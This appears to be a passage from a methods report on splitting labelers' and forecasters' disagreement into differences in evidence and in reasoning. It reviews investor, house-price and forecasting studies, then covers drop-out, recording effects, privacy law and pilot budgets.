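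In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams had the same survey data, but their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organizers recorded each team's analytical choices and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, but these left more than 95% of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

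Teams given the same dataset still choose which variables and cases to use, much as readers of the same long dossier might open different pages. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from using different parts of the evidence, although reasoning determined which parts they used. No team repeated its analysis from scratch without remembering the first attempt, so these experiments can't separate lasting differences between teams from choices that a team might have made differently on another day.

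### Investors who share a method

Investors who disagree about a stock may know different things or may interpret the same news differently. Cookson and Niessner (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Don't We Agree?*, using messages from StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users can mark a message as bullish if they expect the stock to do well or bearish if they expect it to do poorly. Software classified the unmarked messages. When users join, they also state their general approach, such as technical (looking for patterns in price charts) or fundamental (studying a company's earnings). The analysis covers about 1.4 million messages on 100 companies from January 2013 to September 2014.

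For each company and day, Cookson and Niessner calculated:

disagreement = √(1 − a²)

Here a is the number of bullish messages minus the number of bearish ones, divided by the total. The disagreement measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. It averaged 0.467 across all investors and 0.244 among investors with the same approach, which is 47.7% lower. The researchers attributed that 47.7% of the disagreement to differences in how investors interpret information, and most of the remainder to differences in the information they had.

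The estimate fell from 54% in Cookson and Niessner's June 2016 draft to 47.7% in the November draft, where alternative methods gave a range from 34.3% to 63.5%. The published article, Cookson and Niessner (2020), describes the two parts as about equal.

This split is correct only if investors with the same approach interpret information alike and investors with different approaches have the same information. Both conditions are doubtful. Two technical investors can see opposite patterns in the same chart, and their disagreement would count as a difference in information. A fundamental investor may read company accounts that a technical investor never opens, and any disagreement that results would count as a difference in interpretation.

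Cookson and Niessner checked whether news reached some groups of investors later than others. On days when companies announced earnings, investors of every approach posted more messages, and fundamental investors did not post first. This makes a long delay unlikely, but it doesn't show that everyone read the same parts of the announcement.

Another problem is that a typical company received only ten messages a day, so the 47.7% probably overstates the effect of interpretation somewhat. Suppose investors with each of five approaches post two messages, and every message is equally likely to be bullish or bearish whatever the investor's approach. Two messages will agree half the time by chance, so disagreement within an approach averages 0.5. For all ten messages together, it averages 0.94. The calculation would then attribute 47% of the disagreement to differences between approaches, even though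 approach had no effect. This bias shrinks as the number of messages grows, so it matters less for heavily discussed companies.

The same bias can arise in a labeling study that splits each item's few labelers into groups. Computing the variance by dividing by the number of labels minus one avoids the bias, but it requires leaving out groups with only one label.

### People who choose what to learn

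A survey experiment on house prices comes closer to researched labels, because the researchers knew exactly what information they had shown each person. Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (*Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, 2018) asked more than 1,100 Americans to predict the price of a typical US home at the end of 2017. Participants could then choose one fact to see before predicting again, and accurate predictions could earn a cash reward.

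| Fact | Content | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert forecast for 2017 | +3.6% | 45.5% |
| Price change over the past year | +6.8% | 28.1% |
| Price change over the past ten years | −0.1% per year | 22.1% |
| No information | | 4.3% |

Participants also chose between their preferred fact and various sums of money. The researchers then picked one of these choices at random and carried it out, so some people had to give up little money to see the fact and others had to give up a lot. Because chance partly determined who saw a fact, the researchers could separate the effect of seeing it from changes that would have happened anyway. On average, people moved their forecast 38% of the way toward the fact they saw.

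Making information cheaper didn't bring forecasts closer together. People who faced a low price were 21 percentage points more likely to see their chosen fact than people who faced a high price. But their final forecasts differed from the group's average by 2.21 percentage points on average, compared with 2.13 for people who faced a high price, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the same fact tended to move their forecasts toward it, but those who saw different facts moved their forecasts in different directions.

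These results give a rough estimate of the evidence component. The three facts have a variance of 6.16 squared percentage points when weighted by how many people chose each one. If everyone moves 38% of the way toward their fact, the evidence component has a variance of 0.38² × 6.16 = 0.89. Among people who saw a fact, final forecasts were on average 2.05 points from the mean, which gives a total variance of 6.6 if the forecasts are normally distributed. Different facts would then account for about 13% of the disagreement.

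The result is very different among people who chose and saw the expert forecast. Their average distance fell from 2.19 points to 1.14, compared with 2.05 for everyone who saw a fact. Squaring the ratio of 1.14 to 2.05, to compare variances, gives 69% less disagreement in the forecast group. But people who saw the price change over the past year ended up further apart than they started.

This is probably because the facts differed in how far they were from what people already believed. If two people both start at the average first forecast of 2.2%, and one fully accepts the expert forecast of 3.6% while the other ignores it, they end up 1.4 points apart. With the past year's rise of 6.8%, they end up 4.6 points apart. In our model, this is the interaction. How much agreement a shared dossier produces therefore depends on what is in it.

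The 13% figure is calculated as if people's choice of fact were unrelated to their other beliefs and to how much they trust what they read, which isn't quite true. College graduates chose the expert forecast 50% of the time, compared with 40% for other people, and people who were better with numbers moved further toward the fact they saw. The remaining 87% also includes the effect of whatever participants had read about house prices before the survey, so it can't all be attributed to reasoning.

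A second survey, in 2018, supports the idea that differences in evidence explained little of the disagreement. Fuster and colleagues randomly gave people no information, whichever of two facts they preferred, or both facts. Seeing the preferred fact did not reduce the spread of forecasts, and neither did seeing both, even though everyone who saw both had received the same new evidence.

By contrast, easier access to one common source can reduce disagreement. *Testing Disagreement Models* (Chang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2022) studied the staged introduction of EDGAR, the system that puts US companies' official filings online. Disagreement among investors fell when a company joined the system. EDGAR gave investors easier access to the same documents, whereas lower prices in the house-price experiment let more people see different facts. A faster search tool might likewise add little agreement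 in a labeling study if labelers use it to find different pages.

### Splitting error instead of disagreement

Once researchers learn the right answers, they can check which part of people's judgments tracked the truth. *Bias, Information, Noise* does this for forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence community's tournaments. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

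The model divides a forecaster's performance into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that moves with the outcome, and noise is the rest of the variation. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether two coin flips were both heads. They hear the result of one of these flips and the result of an unrelated flip, but believe they have heard the two flips they are predicting. They predict 100% if both results are heads and 0% otherwise. Over many rounds, these predictions have a variance of 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome is 0.0625, so 0.0625 of the variance is information and the other 0.125 is noise.

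As in the partial information framework, a real event happens if a hidden total, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect impression of this total, Z:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

One comparison used forecasts on 140 questions, made 30 days before the outcome was known, from untrained individuals and from "superforecasters", the top 2% of the previous year's participants, who worked in teams. For untrained individuals, the information value was 0.32 and noise was 1.02, so noise made up 76% of the variance in their impressions. For superforecasters, the information value was 0.60 and noise was 0.28, so noise made up 32%.

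The model also estimates that if the untrained individuals' forecasts became perfect, 55% of the improvement would come from removing noise, 25% from removing bias and 20% from adding the missing information. In all six comparisons between groups, the share for noise was between 49% and 56%.

These percentages can't serve as estimates of the components in our model. If Ines finds a misleading press release, its effect on her answer counts as noise here, although it comes from her evidence, while better use of the same pages counts as information. The percentages also describe error rather than disagreement, and a bias that everyone shares makes forecasts less accurate without making forecasters disagree.

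To separate bias, information and noise, the model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they corrected for them, their forecasts would look the same as those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information. The model also treats everyone in a group as having the same average levels of all three, so it is more useful for choosing a remedy than for explaining why two particular people differ. In the follow-up *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and extracted more information.

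### Comparing the results

| Study | Evidence | Result | Main limitation or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Same Wikipedia section | Agreement score of 0.36 | Includes an unknown amount of noise |
| Song and colleagues | Same search results | Agreement score of 0.73; two people disagree 13% of the time | Only 50 claims and three annotators |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Same dataset | 20 of 29 teams found a significant effect | Teams used different parts of the data |
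| Breznau and colleagues | Same dataset | Estimates from large negative to large positive | Teams used different parts of the data |
| Cookson and Niessner | Not recorded | About half of disagreement from interpretation, half from information | Investors with the same approach interpret news alike, and all approaches have the same news |
| Fuster and colleagues | One of three known facts | About 13% of disagreement from different facts, by our calculation | Choice of fact is unrelated to other beliefs |
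| *Bias, Information, Noise* | Not recorded | 55% of removable error from noise, 25% from bias, 20% from missing information | Forecasters don't know their own bias and noise |

Only the investor and house-price studies give anything like an evidence share, and they measure disagreement on different scales. Cookson and Niessner's formula behaves like a standard deviation, the square root of a variance. If we square their two averages before comparing them, the share they attribute to interpretation rises from 48% to about 73%, and the share left for information falls to 27%. Similarly, the 40% drop in variance from sharing evidence in our worked example is only a 23% drop in standard deviation (from 20 to 15.5).

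### Why a share from one task may not fit another

Even on the same scale, a component's share can change when the component itself does not. The table shows two changes to the invented values. In the second row, labelers have enough time to find most of one another's sources, so the evidence component falls to 40. In the third, they have similar training and opinions, so the reasoning component and the interaction fall by three-quarters.

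| | V_E | V_R | V_ER | V_N | Total | Evidence share | Reasoning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 160 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 400 | 40% | 30% |
| Longer searches | 40 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 280 | 14% | 43% |
| More similar labelers | 160 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 280 | 57% | 11% |

With longer searches, the reasoning share rises from 30% to 43%, although the labelers reason exactly as they did before. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the extra time made labelers disagree more about how to interpret evidence. Studies should therefore publish the variances as well as the shares.

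With more time, the evidence component can grow at first, and it shrinks only if labelers search long enough to find the same pages. So a result from five-minute sessions could be too high or too low for five-hour sessions.

The size of the evidence component also depends on how much evidence is available. If one official record settles a question, most labelers will find it and the component will be small. It can be larger when a question has hundreds of relevant pages, but only if those pages support different answers. If fifty newspaper stories repeat one press release, reading different stories will still move labelers' answers by about the same amount.

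Difficulty affects what people disagree about. On an easy item, nearly everyone reaches the same verdict, and the few exceptions may be mistakes such as a misread name. On a harder item, people also have to decide whether indirect evidence is enough or what an ambiguous word means. A project that sends only its hardest items to researchers will probably find more disagreement in reasoning than one that samples items at random.

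The share also depends on how alike the judges are. When superforecasters and untrained people answered the same questions, noise was more than three times as large among the untrained people. Because there are so few studies and their tasks differ so much, a small pilot is a better basis for planning than any percentage from another field.

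## What the recording costs and when it is worth paying for

A pilot that separates disagreement about evidence from disagreement in reasoning takes more work than ordinary labeling, and labelers have to let researchers watch that work. Some labelers drop out because of the research they have to do and others because they are recorded, and both kinds of dropout can distort the result.

### Pay and drop-out

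Research makes labels more expensive even when labelers' sources aren't recorded. Resnick and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.50 to rate an article without research, and $1 if they searched for evidence or reviewed links that others had found. Matching a single journalist cost about $4 either way, for four workers with research or eight without. The researchers' comparison uses eleven workers without research, at $5.50, but by their own estimate 7.7 were enough. The extra pay was worthwhile for higher quality, since eight workers who searched for themselves could match two journalists for $8, while all 54 workers without research, at $27, could not.

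Researchers also have to recruit more people than they need, as the table shows.

| Study | Task | Recording | People lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick and colleagues | Rate without research | None | 59% |
| | Review shared links and rate | None | 61% |
| | Search and rate | Pasted search terms and link | 72% |
| Aslett and colleagues, experiment one | Rate without searching | None | 51% |
| | Search and rate | Pasted search terms and links | 58% |
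| Aslett and colleagues, experiment five | Rate without searching | Extension that saves addresses | 20% |
| | Search and rate | Extension that also saves search results | 62% |
| Roitero and colleagues, first run | Search and rate | Logger built into the task page | 70% |

The percentages measure different things. For Resnick and colleagues, they are the share of people who did not qualify. In that study, 622 of 2,185 people qualified for the own-research task, compared with 623 of 1,530 for the task without research. For Aslett and colleagues, they are the share of people who agreed to take part but did not finish. In Roitero and colleagues' first run, 100 of 334 people finished (30%), 188 abandoned the task (56%) and 46 failed the quality checks too many times (14%).

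Resnick and colleagues used no tracking software, so the extra loss among people who had to search comes from the longer task and its more complex instructions. But people who qualified for the own-research task were more likely to continue. Of these, 80% rated at least one article, compared with 65% of those who qualified for the task without research.

Roitero and colleagues' logger ran inside the task page, so workers had nothing to install. Of the 188 people who quit, 115 left before judging any statements, having seen little more than a questionnaire and three reasoning puzzles. Others may have quit because of the low pay, which was $1.50 for eight statements that took about 30 minutes. Every worker had the logger, so the experiment can't show whether recording affected how many people quit.

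Aslett and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much recording adds to drop-out. Searching raised the drop-out rate by 7 percentage points in the first experiment, which used no extension, and by 42 points in the fifth. Both groups in the fifth experiment had to install an extension, so reluctance to install one shouldn't explain much of the 42-point difference. But the searchers' extension turned itself off if they left a page of Google results within five seconds, and the researchers attribute the difference to this. If they are right, about 35 of the 42 points came from the tool and 7 from the search. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments recruited people through different companies, and only the fifth made full pay depend on a search that the researchers could verify.

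Some people who finished still left no usable log. Aslett and colleagues obtained browsing data for 73% of the searchers' ratings of false articles and 91% of the other group's (their methods section gives 78% for the searchers). Searchers with a log were about 0.8 points more liberal on a seven-point scale than those without one, and they reported higher digital literacy.

### How the losses bias the split

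Drop-out can distort the evidence component, V_E, if searchers drop out at a higher rate than dossier readers. Suppose half of all labelers are careful, with a residual noise of 40, and half are hurried, with a residual noise of 120. If half of the hurried labelers abandon the search but nobody abandons the dossiers, average noise among searchers falls from 80 to 67 and their disagreement falls from 400 to 387. Disagreement among labelers who share a dossier stays at 240, so the estimated V_E is 147 instead of 160. If all the hurried searchers leave, the estimate is 120.

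A swap design avoids this problem by comparing readers with other readers. Researchers can assign dossiers after people have qualified, so the groups start out alike. But the dossiers come only from people who accepted the recording and left a usable log. In Aslett and colleagues' experiment, people with lower digital literacy tended to see less reliable results, and their logs were more likely to be missing. Dossiers from the remaining logs would lack some of the worst evidence and probably make V_E look too small.

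Missing logs are a bigger problem for the overlap regression, which needs a log from both members of a pair. If 73% of sessions have a log and the gaps are random, only 53% of pairs are complete. An item needs three logs to contribute, and an item with four labelers has that many only 70% of the time. Researchers should leave out incomplete pairs. Recording them as having no sources in common would put people who read the same pages in the zero-overlap group and flatten the regression line.

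Researchers usually still have the label when the log is lost, so they can check whether people with and without logs gave similar first guesses and final labels. They can also test the causes of drop-out in advance by randomly assigning people to rate without research, to research without a recorder, or to research with one. Fifty people in each group would be enough to detect a difference in drop-out of 42 percentage points, but not one of 7.

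### Whether people search differently when watched

Labelers who know about the recording may avoid embarrassing sites, open extra pages to look diligent, or use a chatbot on their phone instead of their computer. *Exposed* (2025), a study of the web trackers people encounter, warns that people may not browse as they normally would when they know they are being observed, but doesn't test this.

Studies have found little sign that recording changes how people behave. Lut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *How we browse*, paid 31 people $200 each to let a browser extension record them for 14 days. They expected people to be most aware of the recording at the start, but found no change over time in how much people browsed or what kinds of sites they visited. Yamada, Crichton and colleagues (2022), in *On recruiting and retaining users for security-sensitive longitudinal measurement panels*, examined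 three long-running panels and found that people behaved no differently in their first few weeks than later. *Somebody's Watching Me* found no change in how often people used their smartphones and apps each day, and rather weak effects of tracking overall.

These results don't rule out an effect that lasts as long as the recording. Lut and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their study had agreed to be recorded, so the study had no unobserved group for comparison. The participants were also going about their own lives, whereas a paid labeler knows someone may be judging their work.

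Thinking aloud probably changes a search more than silent logging does, because speaking takes time and attention. A labeler who has to explain why they trust a press release may also notice that they have no good reason and keep looking. Researchers can reduce this effect by having labelers work in silence and then comment on a replay of the log, although some of the reasons they give will be guesses.

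A study can test the effect of recording by turning it off for a random half of the sessions on each item. With 100 items and four sessions per item, the difference in average labels has a standard error of 2 points, so a large shift would be obvious. Changes in disagreement are much harder to detect because their standard error is about 80. Recording could reduce disagreement from 400 to 300 without the study clearly showing it.

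### Privacy and consent

Logs can contain personal information about labelers that the study doesn't need. Someone checking a claim about a diabetes drug may also look up their own prescription, and a labeler's queries about a politician can suggest how they vote. A saved copy of a logged-in page may show an inbox or a medical record.

A labeler who agrees to the recording has not necessarily agreed to a swap. *Privacy and trust attitudes in the intent to volunteer for data-tracking research* draws on the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy norms depend on context. People may accept that a search engine records their queries to improve its results, but object if it passes them to marketers. Similarly, a labeler who lets researchers study a log may not expect other labelers to read the saved pages. The consent form should say that other labelers will read them, what the software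 saves, and how long the researchers will keep it.

Experts whom labelers consult have not joined the study, so before asking a question, the labeler should explain that researchers will keep the answer and may show it to others. Researchers can replace the expert's name with a code, as long as they use the same code whenever labelers consult that person. A code won't always hide the expert's identity, since a town like Harlow Bay may have only one traffic engineer. If the expert objects, the labeler should log only that a conversation took place, and the researchers should leave that session out of the swap.

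The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), limits the automated systems that digital labor platforms use to monitor people. These systems may not collect personal data while someone is not offering or doing platform work. They also may not process data about private conversations or emotional states, or use personal data to infer a worker's health or political opinions.

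The EU's Platform Work Directive may well cover paid labeling. It applies to online work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based (Mondaq, *EU Platform Work Directive*), and data encoding is one example of such work (Linklaters, *The Platform Work Directive has been published*). Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026), so the rules still differ between countries.

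Researchers who want to identify like-minded labelers should ask about political views directly, with the option to decline, rather than infer them from queries. Close monitoring may also affect workers' employment status. The EU directive presumes that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work, and The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) lists automated monitoring among the relevant facts. The directive's duties fall on platforms, so whether they extend to a university's own browser extension may depend on national law and on who runs the software. A research team should settle this with the platform before recruiting.

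The simplest safeguard is a separate browser profile with no personal accounts signed in. The software should record only in that profile, only during the session, and never on email, banking or health-portal sites. It can also remove sensitive data before anything leaves the device, as a phone app in one of Yamada and colleagues' panels does with phone numbers, card numbers and passwords. People can also withdraw with one click, which deletes all the data collected from their device.

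Data-protection law in the EU and the UK lets people withdraw their consent at any time. The consent form should tell labelers that if they withdraw after other people have judged their dossier, the researchers can delete the log and stop using the dossier, but those people will already have read it.

Lut and colleagues shortened each web address to its domain name, so that a Facebook address, for example, would no longer contain a user's name. Domain names are too coarse for measuring overlap because they don't distinguish between pages on the same site. Hashing keeps pages distinct by converting each full address into a string of characters. Two labelers who open the same page get the same string, so researchers can calculate the overlap without seeing the address. The software must remove tracking codes before hashing, because even a small difference between two addresses produces different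 strings.

Hashed addresses are not anonymous, since anyone can hash a list of likely pages and look for matches. Adding a secret key before hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A draft text from the Council of the EU (2026) would consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, so it is prudent to treat hashed logs as personal data. Hashes also can't be used to identify reprints or retrieve the pages for a dossier.

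### A budget for 100 items

The table shows an illustrative budget with invented prices.

| | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sessions, four per item | 400 | $30 | $12,000 |
| Dossier readings, four per item | 400 | $10 | $4,000 |
| Log cleaning, per research session | 400 | $3 | $1,200 |
| Total | | | $17,200 |
| For comparison: two plain researched labels per item | 200 | $30 | $6,000 |

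This budget leaves out software, platform fees and any extra pay for agreeing to be recorded. GESIS, a German social science institute, offered people €5 to install its tracking plugin and €5 for each month of regular use. One of Yamada and colleagues' panels paid $30 for joining and $10 a month. A bonus of $5 per research session would add $2,000 to the budget.

The split itself costs $5,200, the difference between the larger study's $17,200 and the $12,000 that four plain labels per item would cost. Comparing $17,200 with $6,000 exaggerates this cost because the larger study also collects twice as many researched labels.

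Suppose the researchers pick two of each item's four dossiers at random and give each dossier to two readers, using four different readers per item. With the variances from the earlier examples, the estimate of V_E has a standard error of about 41, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80 to 240. The researchers could show that evidence matters, but couldn't reliably distinguish an evidence share of 30% from one of 50%. An overlap regression on the 600 pairs of research sessions would have a standard error of at least 85, even with complete logs. The researchers also can't divide the remaining variance of 240, since nobody judges an item twice.

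The dossier readings also make the average label more reliable:

| Plan for 100 items | Cost | Error variance of the average label |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain labels per item | $6,000 | 200 |
| Four plain labels per item | $12,000 | 100 |
| Four research sessions and four dossier readings per item | $17,200 | 80 |
| Five or six plain labels per item | $17,200 | 70 |

A study that records labelers' sources to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement in reasoning is therefore only slightly less precise than one that spends the same amount on plain labels.

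### When the split would change a decision

Averaging reduces all four components, so a project that only needs reliable averages can buy more labels without finding out why people disagree. This is usually the better choice for a single set of 100 items, because the project will already have its labels by the time it learns how much each component contributes. But more labels won't settle questions of meaning, such as what counts as "reduced".

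The split is more useful before a large project where each judgment is expensive. Suppose a project will pay one doctor $200 to judge each of 1,000 medical claims and has another $40,000 to spend. It could pay four students $10 each per claim to search for evidence, then give the doctor their pooled results. Or it could pay a second doctor to judge 200 of the claims. The table shows the average error variance per claim if the total disagreement between doctors is 400.

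| | If V_E is 160 | If V_E is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence from four students | 280 | 370 |
| Second doctor for 200 claims | 360 | 360 |

Only splitting the disagreement into evidence and reasoning can show which column applies. Buying the students' searches is the better choice if V_E is above about 53, assuming that the doctors use only the students' pages and that the students' findings vary as much as the doctors' own would. A pilot with a standard error of 41 would almost always lead to the right choice if V_E is 160. If V_E is 40, the pilot could easily favor the wrong option, but the mistake would matter little because the two options are almost equally good.

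If every plausible result would lead to the same decision, the pilot is a waste of money. A project can rewrite an unclear instruction for a few hundred dollars without first measuring how much disagreement it causes.

### Cheaper versions

| Version for 100 items | Cost | Estimate of V_E (true value 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget | $17,200 | Standard error 41 |
| Logs and dossiers for 25 random items | $14,300 | Standard error 49 |
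| Two research sessions per item instead of four | $10,600 | Standard error 41 |
| Decisive sources only, no dossiers | $12,000 | None |
| Two research sessions per item, dossiers for the 25 most disputed items | $7,150 | About 280 on average |
| The same, plus dossiers for 25 random other items | $8,300 | Standard error about 60 |

If the researchers log only 25 random items, 300 of the 400 research sessions need no recording, which reduces drop-out and the amount of private data. The table assumes that two people read each of an item's four dossiers. The researchers should choose whole items, because if they logged a random quarter of all sessions, both members of a pair would have a log only one time in 16. The main risk is that the 25 items may not represent the rest, especially if a few topics produce most of the disagreement.

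Cutting the research sessions from four per item to two saves more money. The estimate of V_E stays just as precise because the full budget uses only two dossiers per item. The average labels become less reliable, so this version suits a pilot better than a study that needs the labels.

Asking labelers only for their decisive sources, as Resnick and colleagues did, requires no special software and almost no data cleaning. The answers help reviewers understand individual labels, but they can't replace a record of what people read. People who name the same page may also have judged it alike, so an overlap regression on decisive sources would tend to overstate how much disagreement comes from evidence. Also asking which pages labelers read and rejected would recover some of the missing information.

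Swapping dossiers only on disputed items overstates how much of the disagreement comes from evidence. Suppose two people research and label each item, and we swap dossiers only on the quarter of items with the largest gaps between the two labels. The average disagreement on these items is about 1,160, compared with 400 over all items. The gaps are large partly because the two searches happened to find unusually different evidence, and partly because of the labelers' reasoning and noise. New readers bring their own reasoning and noise, but they get the same unusually different dossiers. If the labels follow a normal distribution, the new readers' disagreement is 240 with the same dossier and 520 with different ones. Evidence then seems to account for about 280 of the 520, or 54%, when its share over all items is 40%.

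Real items may also differ in how hard they are to interpret, which could push the bias the other way. If disputed items tend to contain ambiguous words, readers will disagree about them more than usual even with the same dossier.

The researchers can correct both biases by also swapping dossiers on a random 25 of the other 75 items and counting each of those three times. In this example, V_E is about 280 on the disputed items and 120 on the others, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 280 + 0.75 × 120 = 160, which is the correct value. This estimate is about as precise as one from 50 randomly chosen items, and every disputed item gets four more judgments. Researchers who only want to settle the disputed items can skip the extra 25, but they shouldn't report the resulting split as if it applied to the whole set.
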